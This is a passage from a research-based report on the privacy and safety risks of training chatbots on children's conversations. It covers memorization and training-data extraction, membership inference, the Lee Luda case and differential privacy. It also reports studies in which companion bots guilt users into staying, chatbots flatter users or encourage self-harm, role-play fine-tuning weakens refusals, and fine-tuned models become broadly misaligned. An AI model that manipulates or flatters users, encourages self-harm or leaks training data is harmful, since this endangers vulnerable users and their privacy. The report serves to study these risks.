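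This is a good argument for some uses of real conversations, mainly training classifiers and testing models. It is a much weaker argument for pretraining on whole chat logs, which also teaches the model to predict the child's name. It is not a reason to train a model to imitate the chatbot's original reply, which may be what needs fixing.

Developers' reports fit this narrower reading. In 2025, OpenAI used data from real conversations and other evidence to measure where ChatGPT went wrong with people in distress. It then trained the model further with help from its panel of clinicians, but did not disclose whether that training included real users' messages. Experts found that the new GPT-5 model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult self-harm conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations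 about mental health.

Anthropic says it trained Claude on a similar mixture of people's judgements about how Claude should act and data that the company generated from its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. For one test, the company used real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through the feedback button. Claude had to continue these conversations after an older model had already replied, sometimes badly.

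That test gives the best evidence for keeping some real chats. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single invented messages that showed clear risk, but its score fell to 56% in longer invented conversations and 36% in real ones. The next model, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6%, 86% and 91%. Real text doesn't fully explain Opus 4.1's low score on the real conversations, because taking over from a bad reply is harder by design. But those conversations still revealed a failure that didn't show up in the single messages, where the two models scored almost the same.

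Tests like these need few conversations. OpenAI's automated self-harm test had just over 1,000, a tiny fraction of the conversations ChatGPT users in crisis have in a week. Training classifiers may take more, but the published safety work gives little reason to think a company would need everyone's chats by default.

Expert writing is better than real logs for the chatbot's side of the conversation, because a clinician can write the answer the child should have received. It is also better for age-suitable answers. OpenAI bases its rules for under-18s on developmental science and expert advice, neither of which requires storing teenagers' chats. Experts are less useful for the child's side. A psychiatrist knows how a 13-year-old talks in a clinic, but the child may write very differently to a companion character.

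Synthetic messages are cheap to produce and can cover rare situations, but a model's examples of distress reflect what it has already learned about distress. If a classifier misses a kind of hint because no one at the company has thought of it, the company is unlikely to ask a model to generate it. And if the generating model was trained on private chats, some of their content can appear in the synthetic messages, as the last row of the table shows.

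Donated conversations would fill part of this gap. An adult who has recovered could look back through old chats and choose which to give. That is much better consent than accepting terms in the middle of a crisis, as Crisis Text Line's users did. A child would need a parent's consent to donate, but some children confide in a chatbot because they can't tell their parents. Donated chats would also underrepresent people who never recover or never want to see their chats again. Pressing a feedback button is a weaker kind of donation, because someone who wants to complain about a reply may not expect the company to keep the whole conversation.

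No developer appears to have published an experiment measuring how much real chats improve a self-harm classifier. This would involve training two classifiers, one on expert-written and synthetic messages alone and the other on those plus donated chats from teenagers, and then comparing how many real cases each one misses in donated chats that were not used to train either.

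## When a model repeats what it was trained on

No filter catches every child, so some protected users' conversations will end up in training data. Suppose the 12-year-old's log is among them. The model may memorize parts of it, storing them in its weights. If it later gives a user that text or a close copy, this is called regurgitation. Regurgitation can happen by accident, when a stranger's ordinary message resembles hers, or through extraction, when someone deliberately tries to get training data out of the model. A model can also memorize text and never regurgitate it if no prompt triggers it.

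In **membership inference**, someone who already has a particular text tries to find out whether it was in the training data. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) distinguishes this from user inference, where the aim is to find out whether a developer used any text by a certain person. The answer to either question can be sensitive, even if the model never prints a child's name. If a company fine-tunes a model only on conversations with people in crisis, anyone who can show that the girl's messages were among them has learned something about her mental health.

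### How researchers measure memorization

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed the main methods for studying memorization between 2019 and 2022. They planted invented secrets in training data to see whether a model would reveal them, extracted real training text from GPT-2, and measured how often larger models could finish a passage from their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a team led by Milad Nasr extracted training data from ChatGPT, even though chatbots had seemed safer because they answer a message instead of continuing it and often refuse suspicious requests. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats it as settled that some current commercial models have memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted text, and adds that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text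 from a model's earlier training. A chatbot's refusal to repeat a text is therefore poor evidence that the text isn't in its weights.

In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The model picks the likeliest token at each step, so it gives the same answer every time. Real chatbots choose tokens partly at random, and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculated the probability p that one attempt yields the passage. The chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is:

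P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a training passage on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. In one example, the usual test, which always picks the most likely token, failed because the correct token ranked second at one point in the passage. When tokens were instead sampled according to their probabilities, the same model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

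The researchers tried this on 10,000 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose staff emails are public and were in the models' training data. A model with 2.8 billion weights completed 1.3% of the emails in the usual test and about 9% with unlimited attempts. A model with 12 billion weights completed 3.1% and 16%. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, the researchers ran the same test on emails the smaller model had never seen. Even with a very large number of attempts, it reproduced under 1% of those, compared with more than 5% of the emails in its training data.

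These percentages don't transfer to the girl's log, because the models are old and the researchers warned that Enron emails may not represent the rest of the training data. The test also gives the model 50 tokens of the real text to start from. A stranger wouldn't have that text, but a parent would, and so would a classmate with a screenshot of her first message.

### What makes memorization more likely

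Larger models memorize more. In the Enron test, the share of emails that a model completed at the first attempt rose from 0.8% at 1 billion weights to 3.1% at 12 billion. Repetition also increases memorization. Among phone numbers that appeared several times in the training data, Hayes and colleagues found that models reproduced the frequently repeated ones more often.

Chat logs can contain more repetition than is apparent. If a developer turned every reply into a separate training example that included the preceding conversation, the girl's first message would appear in every example from her conversation. Removing duplicates helps, but the software has to detect overlapping histories.

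Distinctive details are easier to recover than common ones. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that put chat conversations containing different kinds of secret into a model's pretraining data once, four times or 16 times. Rare tokens consistently leaked the most, and an unusual surname or the name of a small school may leak in the same way. In the same project, the model could also complete a significant number of 1,000 passages that the researchers had removed from its training data, so an exact match doesn't always prove that the model saw that text.

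In October 2026, researchers at OpenAI published one of the experiments most relevant to chat logs. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models to turn rough emails into polite ones. Some training examples were canaries, which are invented records containing a secret, in this case a four-digit code. The chatbot's reply always contained the code. The user's message contained it in some examples, and in others the researchers had blanked it out. They computed the loss only on the reply, as chatbot developers commonly do.

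Afterwards, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model found each one, and calculated:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code ranked first has an exposure of about 13.3, while one in the middle of the list, where chance would put it on average, has an exposure of 1. Exposure can reveal partial memorization even if the model never outputs the code.

When the user's message contained the code, the models barely memorized it, even after many repetitions. They could predict the code by copying it from the message, so training did little to store it in the weights. When the message didn't contain the code, the models could predict it only by learning which code belonged to which email, and their later recall could become reliable.

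This is partly good news for the girl. If she types her name and the companion replies "Goodnight" with her name after it, a model fine-tuned only on the companion's side can copy the name from her message instead of memorizing it. But if software removes her name from her message and misses it in the reply, the developer has accidentally recreated the riskier version of the experiment. Removing names only from the user's messages may therefore do more harm than leaving them all in. The same problem could arise if the companion took her name from a memory note that the training example leaves out.

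Pretraining offers less of this protection because it trains the model to predict the girl's words as well as the companion's. When her name first appears, the model can't copy it from earlier in the conversation.

In the OpenAI experiments, codes that appeared only a few times but very late in training could be more exposed than codes that appeared far more often earlier. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so a small set of recent chats used for fine-tuning could carry more risk than its size suggests.

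How well a model memorized one canary also depended on how often the others appeared. In one test, a model with 1.7 billion weights was trained on codes that each appeared between two and 64 times. Codes that appeared twice had exposure well above chance, and the model could reproduce many of those that appeared four times. When every code appeared just twice, exposure fell to chance. A company therefore can't conclude from testing a few planted secrets that two repetitions are safe, since the result may change when it adds someone else's data. The study's largest language model had about 20 billion weights, and four-digit codes are much simpler than a child's account of her week, so the results may not hold for larger models or real conversations.

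### Reward models and practice prompts

Fine-tuning a model on a conversation and using the conversation to score answers carry very different risks of regurgitation. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared these risks using about 6,500 short programs that another model had written for the study. They counted a program as memorized if the trained model nearly reproduced a missing part and a control model that had never seen the program didn't. They needed the control because a person or model that programs well can guess much of a program's next line without having seen it.

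| How the researchers used the programs | Share memorized |
|---|---|
| Examples to imitate in fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Examples for training the reward model | 0.9% |
| Prompts to practise on, with the reward model scoring the answers | Under 0.5%, after 70 passes |
| Direct training on preferences, with no reward model | 18.2% to 19.5% |

The low figure for the reward model makes sense because, although the reward model may process the whole text, it passes on only a score, which carries very little information. The researchers also invented file paths containing people's names to imitate personal data. The model repeated these in 50% of cases after fine-tuning and in none after training through the reward model.

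The last row of the table covers a popular shortcut, which is to train the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers. A model trained this way memorized about as much as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, although it repeated very few of the invented file paths. So the same thumbs-up could expose the girl's conversation much more under one training method than another, and companies rarely disclose which method they use.

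Reward-based training doesn't reliably erase what a model memorized earlier. Of 319 programs that one model had memorized in fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorized after reward-based training.

Pappu and colleagues mostly studied code and fairly small models. They repeated some tests on larger models and ordinary language, including chatbot conversations, and again found little memorization from the reward model or the practice prompts.

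Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, give a reason not to treat those low rates as zero. They studied models whose developers publish their training data, so they could compare the models' output with the originals. They collected what the models produced when given no question to answer. A model trained by trial and error on maths problems reproduced some of the problems word for word. For some training questions, this training had raised the probability of the model producing the exact text from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. By the formula above, 100,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing such a question at least once.

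They also collected a million outputs from another model, OLMo 2, and looked for training examples with nearly the same meaning. Methods that compare texts letter by letter would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches they found. For instance, one output repeated a maths question from the training data with different wrong answers, and letter-by-letter comparison scored the two as only 70% alike.

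For personal data, the looser measure is useful because it catches near copies that could still identify someone. A classmate could recognize the girl from a near copy of her story even if no sentence were identical. But the measure also counts near copies that don't reveal anyone's phone number because the digits have changed.

Barbero and colleagues then trained new models on the text they had extracted, and these did about as well as the originals on most tests. Companies often train one model on another's output, so training data can pass to a second company that never had the logs. The extraction method requires access that users of closed chatbots such as ChatGPT don't normally have.

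### Finding out whether someone's data was used

A parent might want to know whether a company trained on a particular conversation, but current methods can't determine this with any confidence. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for inferring whether a text was in the training data of the OLMo 2 models. It matched texts that had been in the training data with similar texts that hadn't, so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting a difference in date or vocabulary. The texts from the later stages of training included WildChat conversations.

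Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the best methods picked the training text 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Detection got easier as models grew to 13 billion weights but not beyond that, and maths exercises were much easier to detect than other text. When the researchers stopped matching the two groups of text, some methods' scores changed by up to 42 percentage points, so a high score may only reflect an ability to tell old text from new. Most of these methods also need the exact probabilities a model assigns to words, which are often unavailable for commercial chatbots.

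A result from a method that succeeds 68% of the time would be weak evidence in a complaint or a lawsuit. The company's records of what it trained on would be much stronger evidence.

User inference can work better because it pools many texts by one person. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, assumed that the attacker has some of a person's writing but not the pieces in the training data. For each text x, the attacker compares the probability from the fine-tuned model with the probability from a similar model that never saw this person's writing, and averages over the m texts:

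score = (1/m) × Σ log( p_fine-tuned(x) / p_reference(x) )

The score is about 1.1 if fine-tuning made the texts three times as probable under the model, and about zero if it made no difference. A high score suggests that the developer trained the model on something by the same writer.

For Enron emails, this method had an 88% chance of ranking a person whose emails were in the training data above one whose emails weren't. The chance was 66% for news sites and 56% for Reddit users. Enron had only 136 senders, each of whom made up a good part of the data, while the Reddit set had more than 5,000 users. A general chatbot with a billion users is more like Reddit, but a small companion app that fine-tunes on a few hundred devoted users is more like Enron.

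Habits of speech make a person easier to detect in training data. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same five tokens into everything by one news source, the success rate for detecting that source rose from 63% to 69%. A child who greets her AI companion with the same pet name every night creates a similar repeated pattern.

The most practical remedy they found is to cap how much text each person contributes. For the artificial users with inserted phrases, success fell from 77% with 100 documents per user to almost chance with five. A chatbot company could easily impose such a cap, and it would most protect heavy users, who may include the loneliest children.

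### Whether this has happened to a child

There appears to be no public case of anyone recovering a child's private chat from the weights of a leading commercial model. This is some comfort, but outsiders would find such a case hard to recognize. When ChatGPT reproduces a newspaper article, a researcher can look up the original. But if a chatbot gives a girl's first name, a school and a sentence about self-harm, a stranger can't tell whether the girl exists or the model invented her, and only the company could check, because it has the logs.

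The known leaks of chats happened in simpler ways. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a report that 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok had become exposed on Google, where people could read them without the model's weights.

### Scatter Lab and Lee Luda

The best-documented case of a chatbot revealing other people's private conversations comes from South Korea, and it involved children's data. Scatter Lab ran two relationship-advice apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. In late 2020, the company launched Lee Luda (also written "Iruda"), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It drew more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month.

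Complaints followed in January 2021. Some were about Luda's racist and homophobic remarks. Others were about privacy, because Luda had begun giving out advice app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated and announced its decision on April 28, 2021. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", but the commission held that people who logged in to get dating advice couldn't have expected their messages to be used to train Luda. The company had also posted models on the code-sharing site GitHub together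 with 1,431 messages that included 22 first names and 34 locations.

The commission found that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent. The services didn't check age at sign-up, and they collected data from more than 200,000 such children, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. That number covers the two advice apps and Luda together, so it doesn't show how many children's messages went into the model. The other people in the conversations, who may also have included children, had not consented.

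The penalty for eight violations was 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users.

Luda's leaks probably came from a database rather than from the model's weights. According to Jo, the software chose each of Luda's replies from a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. If one of those messages contained a bank account number, Luda could send it to a stranger word for word even if the model had memorized nothing. The published accounts don't trace individual leaks, but the way the system worked strongly supports this explanation.

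Luda is therefore an example of what can happen when a company reuses private messages carelessly, but it provides little evidence of how much a modern chatbot memorizes. The remedy also differs because an engineer can delete a single message from a database but not from a model's weights.

In January 2021, Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy Luda's database and trained model once the investigations were over, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The company would delete the original messages from the advice apps only for users who asked. It also said that the model posed absolutely no risk of leaking personal data because it stored data as numerical values. This argument is wrong in general, since every model in the experiments above also consists of numbers. It may have been closer to the truth for Luda, whose model mainly had to choose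 among stored sentences.

Some users sued, and on June 12, 2025, more than four years after Luda gave out the account numbers, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company hadn't obtained clear, meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that damages were 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or about $73 to $290, and that Scatter Lab had appealed.

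### Differential privacy

Removing duplicates and capping each person's text make memorization less likely, but neither comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does. During training, the program works out how each record would change the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one record was there. In the formula, M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results:

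P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose that training without the girl's chat has a one in a million chance of producing a model that completes a certain sentence with the name of her school. If ε is 2, including her chat can multiply that chance by at most e², to about 7.4 in a million, leaving δ aside. This limit holds for any future extraction method, because it applies to the trained model itself.

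But the guarantee covers one record, and the girl may have several. For k records, ε in the formula becomes k × ε. With five chats, the limit rises to e¹⁰ in a million, or about 2.2%. With seven, it passes 100%, so the guarantee no longer gives any protection. A teenager with 300 chats would need an ε of less than 0.007 for each chat to get the protection that an ε of 2 gives someone with a single chat.

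That is a worst case, but the experiments by Kandpal and colleagues show that the problem is real. They fine-tuned a small model on the Enron emails with differential privacy for single emails:

| Protection for single emails | Success at telling whose emails were used | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 2.43 |
| ε = 32 | 67.9% | 2.67 |
| ε = 8 | 66.7% | 2.71 |
| ε = 2 | 64.7% | 2.77 |

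Protecting single emails helped, but it didn't hide the people who wrote them, half of whom had sent at least 279. The protection also raised the model's loss from 2.43 to 2.77, which means it gave the correct next token about 29% less probability on average, and lengthened training from an hour and a half to 24 hours. When the attacker was allowed only 1% false alarms, a strict test, the private models exposed more people than the unprotected one. But the percentages are consistent with six or seven people identified instead of three, which is too few to prove much.

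Google trained VaultGemma, released in September 2025, with differential privacy throughout pretraining. The model has 1 billion weights and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2, and Google detected no memorization in its tests. Google rated the model's quality as about equal to that of models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than to each user, and a teenager who chats for three hours could fill many sequences. Google acknowledged that protecting whole users would be better when a developer knows which data belongs to whom, and a chatbot company with user accounts usually does.

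User-level differential privacy treats everything from one person as a single unit. The same limit on influence then applies to a girl with 300 chats and a girl with one. But the developer loses much of what heavy users wrote, and the noise must hide one person among a million instead of one chat among 100 million. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues wrote that such methods worked for small models but did not yet scale to large ones. Researchers have since worked on user-level methods for fine-tuning language models. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites some of them, but its own method protects prompts instead of people. No large developer appears to have announced a user-level guarantee for a leading chatbot.

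The largest companies can most easily offer a differential privacy guarantee, because the noise it requires reduces a model's quality less when the training data comes from hundreds of millions of users. A companion chatbot start-up with a few thousand users would lose far more quality, even though its users may have confided more.

Theory is more encouraging than practice so far. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that in two idealized language-learning tasks, the usual form of differential privacy need not slow the rate of learning. It also warns against using such a guarantee to justify releasing a model without further review, because differential privacy protects individual contributions but does not make the content safe. For example, if thousands of lonely children receive the same kind of reply from a companion, a model can learn to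 give that reply without revealing anything about any one child.

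## What a model learns by imitating companion conversations

A model can pick up a companion chatbot's habits from a conversation without memorizing any of it. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a 12-year-old's whole chat log, each of the companion's replies becomes an example to imitate, whether or not it was good for her. If she said goodnight and the companion begged her to stay, training makes the model more likely to beg when a user says goodnight.

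In fine-tuning, her own words are usually only the prompt, so the model learns how to answer someone who writes like her. Pretraining on her words also makes the model better at imitating an unhappy 12-year-old, but that is a less direct way to produce a harmful chatbot. The format of the training data seems to matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people did not reliably make models misbehave more widely, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses based on the same content did.

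### What the transcripts contain

The best evidence on what minors write to chatbots comes from *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026). It analysed what 3,363 American minors typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025, as recorded by a keyboard that came with a parental monitoring app. Each of the 42,355 records contains everything one child typed into one app on one day. In 62% of records, the child used the chatbot as a tool, for homework or questions, but 15% contained sexual role-play and 8% romantic role-play. Both kinds of role-play were relatively more common among younger users. Records with violence or sexual role-play had the most words, so these subjects make up a larger share of the text than of the records.

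Some of the users counted as children may be parents on a shared tablet. The keyboard also didn't record the chatbots' replies, which a fine-tuned model would imitate.

The largest collection of companion chatbot replies is in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which gathered 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. The researchers and GPT-4o, which labelled most of the excerpts, found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29%. In the 2,000 excerpts that people coded by hand, they found it in 23%. Of the harmful excerpts, 16.3% showed sexual misconduct, 6.2% control, 3.5% manipulation and 2.9% encouragement or acceptance of self-harm or suicide. Some underage users complained of sexual advances.

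Fewer than one in 100 of the excerpts are self-harm cases. The share in ordinary use is probably even lower, because people post the conversations that amused, moved or upset them. Many of the excerpts also predate today's models.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) avoided this selection problem by starting new conversations with the apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two researchers judged whether the app's reply used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving. Replies did so after 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None did on Flourish, an app built for wellbeing, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to use these tactics.

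In a separate experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that such replies keep people chatting. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the chatbot said a plain goodbye, and 3.6 more after it hinted that it had one more thing to say. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference, but a developer who looked only at the length of the log might think the conversation had gone well.

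Conversations that went badly wrong contain more of this material. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had been harmed by their chatbot use, according to the users or their families. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of truth or the user's interests. In 21% of their messages, the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%.

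The 70% includes messages that only summarized what the user said, which a good counsellor also does. The researchers chose these logs because someone had come to harm, so the figures describe the worst part of a company's data. The four participants who gave their ages were all between 30 and 55.

Ordinary companion logs look better. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. When users were distressed, Replika mostly asked questions and offered warmth, GPT-4.1 gave advice, and Character.AI followed no single pattern. However, over four weeks with the same users, GPT-4.1 asked fewer and fewer follow-up questions when they were distressed. A model trained on such logs would imitate much that is harmless or kind, along with the harmful behaviour mixed in with it.

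### The same messages with warmer replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) showed how much the replies alone can change a model in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations from a public collection and had every chatbot reply rewritten to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them factual and medical questions with checkable answers.

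The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, and the warm models often erred by agreeing with the belief.

For two of the models, the researchers repeated the training with the same user messages but cold, brief replies. Errors then ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. Since only the replies differed between the two versions, the damage came from their style.

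This is the closest experiment to the girl's case, because her companion's replies were warm too. But the conversations were ordinary chatbot exchanges rather than companion logs, and the tests don't show how a warm model would answer a girl who says she deserves to be hurt. The warm models still refused openly harmful requests about as often as before.

### Role-play

Fine-tuning on role-play can weaken that safeguard. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests. The trained versions refused 74.8% on average, and those playing villains refused the least. A version playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful voice to justify a harmful answer.

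The researchers also developed a safer method, SaRFT. For each training example, it compares the original model with two copies, one with instructions to play the character and one with instructions to be unsafe. It calculates how much more likely each copy is than the original to write the reply:

role score = log( p_role(reply) / p_original(reply) )

unsafe score = log( p_unsafe(reply) / p_original(reply) )

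If the unsafe score is higher, SaRFT treats the example as risky. It still trains on it, but adds a penalty when the model's answers there move away from the original model's. With ten of the characters and three sets of harmful requests, the average refusal rates were:

| Model | Before | Ordinary role-play training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
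| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The models played their characters about equally well with either method, so much of the safety loss comes from how developers train on role-play and is avoidable. The requests in these tests were blunt, though. A teenager's hint at self-harm in the middle of a story is harder to handle than a direct question about how to build a weapon.

Another project looked for risky examples in real chats. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, described it in *Persona vectors* (2025). They prompted a model to be sycophantic and then to avoid sycophancy, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction inside the model that corresponds to sycophancy, which they called a persona vector. They made similar vectors for other traits, including malice and a tendency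 to invent facts. They could then score a training example before using it:

score = (position of the training reply along the vector) − (position of the model's own reply to the same message)

A positive score means the training reply is more sycophantic, by this measure, than what the model would have written on its own, so imitating it should make the model more sycophantic.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, for traits such as sycophancy. Training on conversations that scored high for a trait strengthened it more than training on random ones. Some of the examples that scored high for sycophancy were requests for romantic or sexual role-play. They didn't look like flattery to a human reader, and a language model asked to find sycophantic examples had missed them.

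This is the most direct evidence that romantic role-play in ordinary chat data can make a model more sycophantic. But it is an observation about some high-scoring examples and does not measure the effect of role-play alone. The people in that collection were also mostly trying out models, and their ages are unknown.

### Bad examples that spread

Imitation can also change behaviour that the training examples never covered. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In one answer, it suggested a hitman to someone tired of her husband. With GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers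 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this **emergent misalignment**. Other researchers have produced it by training models on bad medical advice, which is closer to what a companion might give, at rates of up to 40%.

In the control experiments, where the user in each example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model learned to write it but didn't become harmful elsewhere. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from the assistant's apparent intent. If so, companion logs in which the assistant plays a vampire at the user's request may be fairly harmless as training data, while logs in which it pretends to be heartbroken to keep a child online may not be. Nobody seems to have compared the two. Zhao's experiment is also a reason not to rely on this distinction, because the models that played villains lost some of their refusals even though they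 were openly playing characters.

The amount of bad data also matters. Betley and colleagues describe a later experiment in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Even among the Replika excerpts that users chose to post, only 29% were harmful. A large developer that mixes a few companion chats into its data is probably far below any such threshold, although the threshold for emotional manipulation could differ. A model can also learn to plead with users to stay whenever they say goodbye without becoming harmful in other ways.

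The spread of sycophancy from one subject to others seems partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes models trained to be sycophantic when giving legal or medical advice. The rate at which a model showed a trained persona in the subject it was trained on often predicted the rate in other subjects. Careful earlier training may not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model misaligned more broadly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data all became misaligned after this kind of fine-tuning, including one pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI.

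*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all these results. The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to small details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad replies differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick cure disappeared, and they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

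In **subliminal learning**, a trait passes from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that might refer to owls and trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the sequences. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

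If subliminal learning occurred with companion replies, deleting every openly manipulative message from a log might not remove the companion's influence. But the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so the risk would be greater for a company that trains a new version of its companion on the old version's chats than for an outsider that copies them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect results from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. The best-known results are hard to check because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. For companion logs, subliminal learning is the weakest of the risks described here.

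### No direct test with children's conversations

No public experiment appears to have trained a model on minors' companion conversations and then measured harm to minors. The closest studies each cover one part of this. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21, but only to select eight excerpts to discuss with parents and experts.

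*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a small pilot study of finished chatbots. Researchers posed as troubled teenagers and proposed harmful plans, such as a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity". Two companion bots endorsed 58% of the proposals, and eight therapy bots endorsed 25%. The companion figure is based on only 12 responses and does not show what data the bots were trained on.

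There is also some evidence against a steady decline. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that newer chatbots respond much better than older ones when a simulated young person states suicidal intent directly. Companies trained on more and more user chats over the same period, so any harm from imitation was too small to outweigh their safety training on this measure. The review also cites a test with a fictional 13-year-old in which 44% of responses were harmful, so the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of conversation.

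Imitating manipulative replies to children would probably teach a model to manipulate, because the training formula is the same whatever the user's age. The size of the effect is unknown, and depends on how many such replies get past a company's filters and how much of the effect later training reverses. A small companion app company that fine-tunes mainly on its own logs would be at greater risk than OpenAI or Google.

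### Using the same transcripts to teach better replies

The girl's conversation could also help make a model safer if the developer changes what the model imitates, most simply by keeping her message and replacing the companion's reply with a better one. Ibrahim's cold replies show that the same user messages can be harmless when paired with different replies, though a replacement needn't be cold. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training for warmth made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. This reduced the problem in experiments on four models, so a developer may be able to keep much of the warmth by training the model on replies that are warm but don't give in.

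A developer can also keep the bad reply and label it as bad. In direct preference optimization, a common method of training on pairs of answers, the model sees both replies and the training program pushes down:

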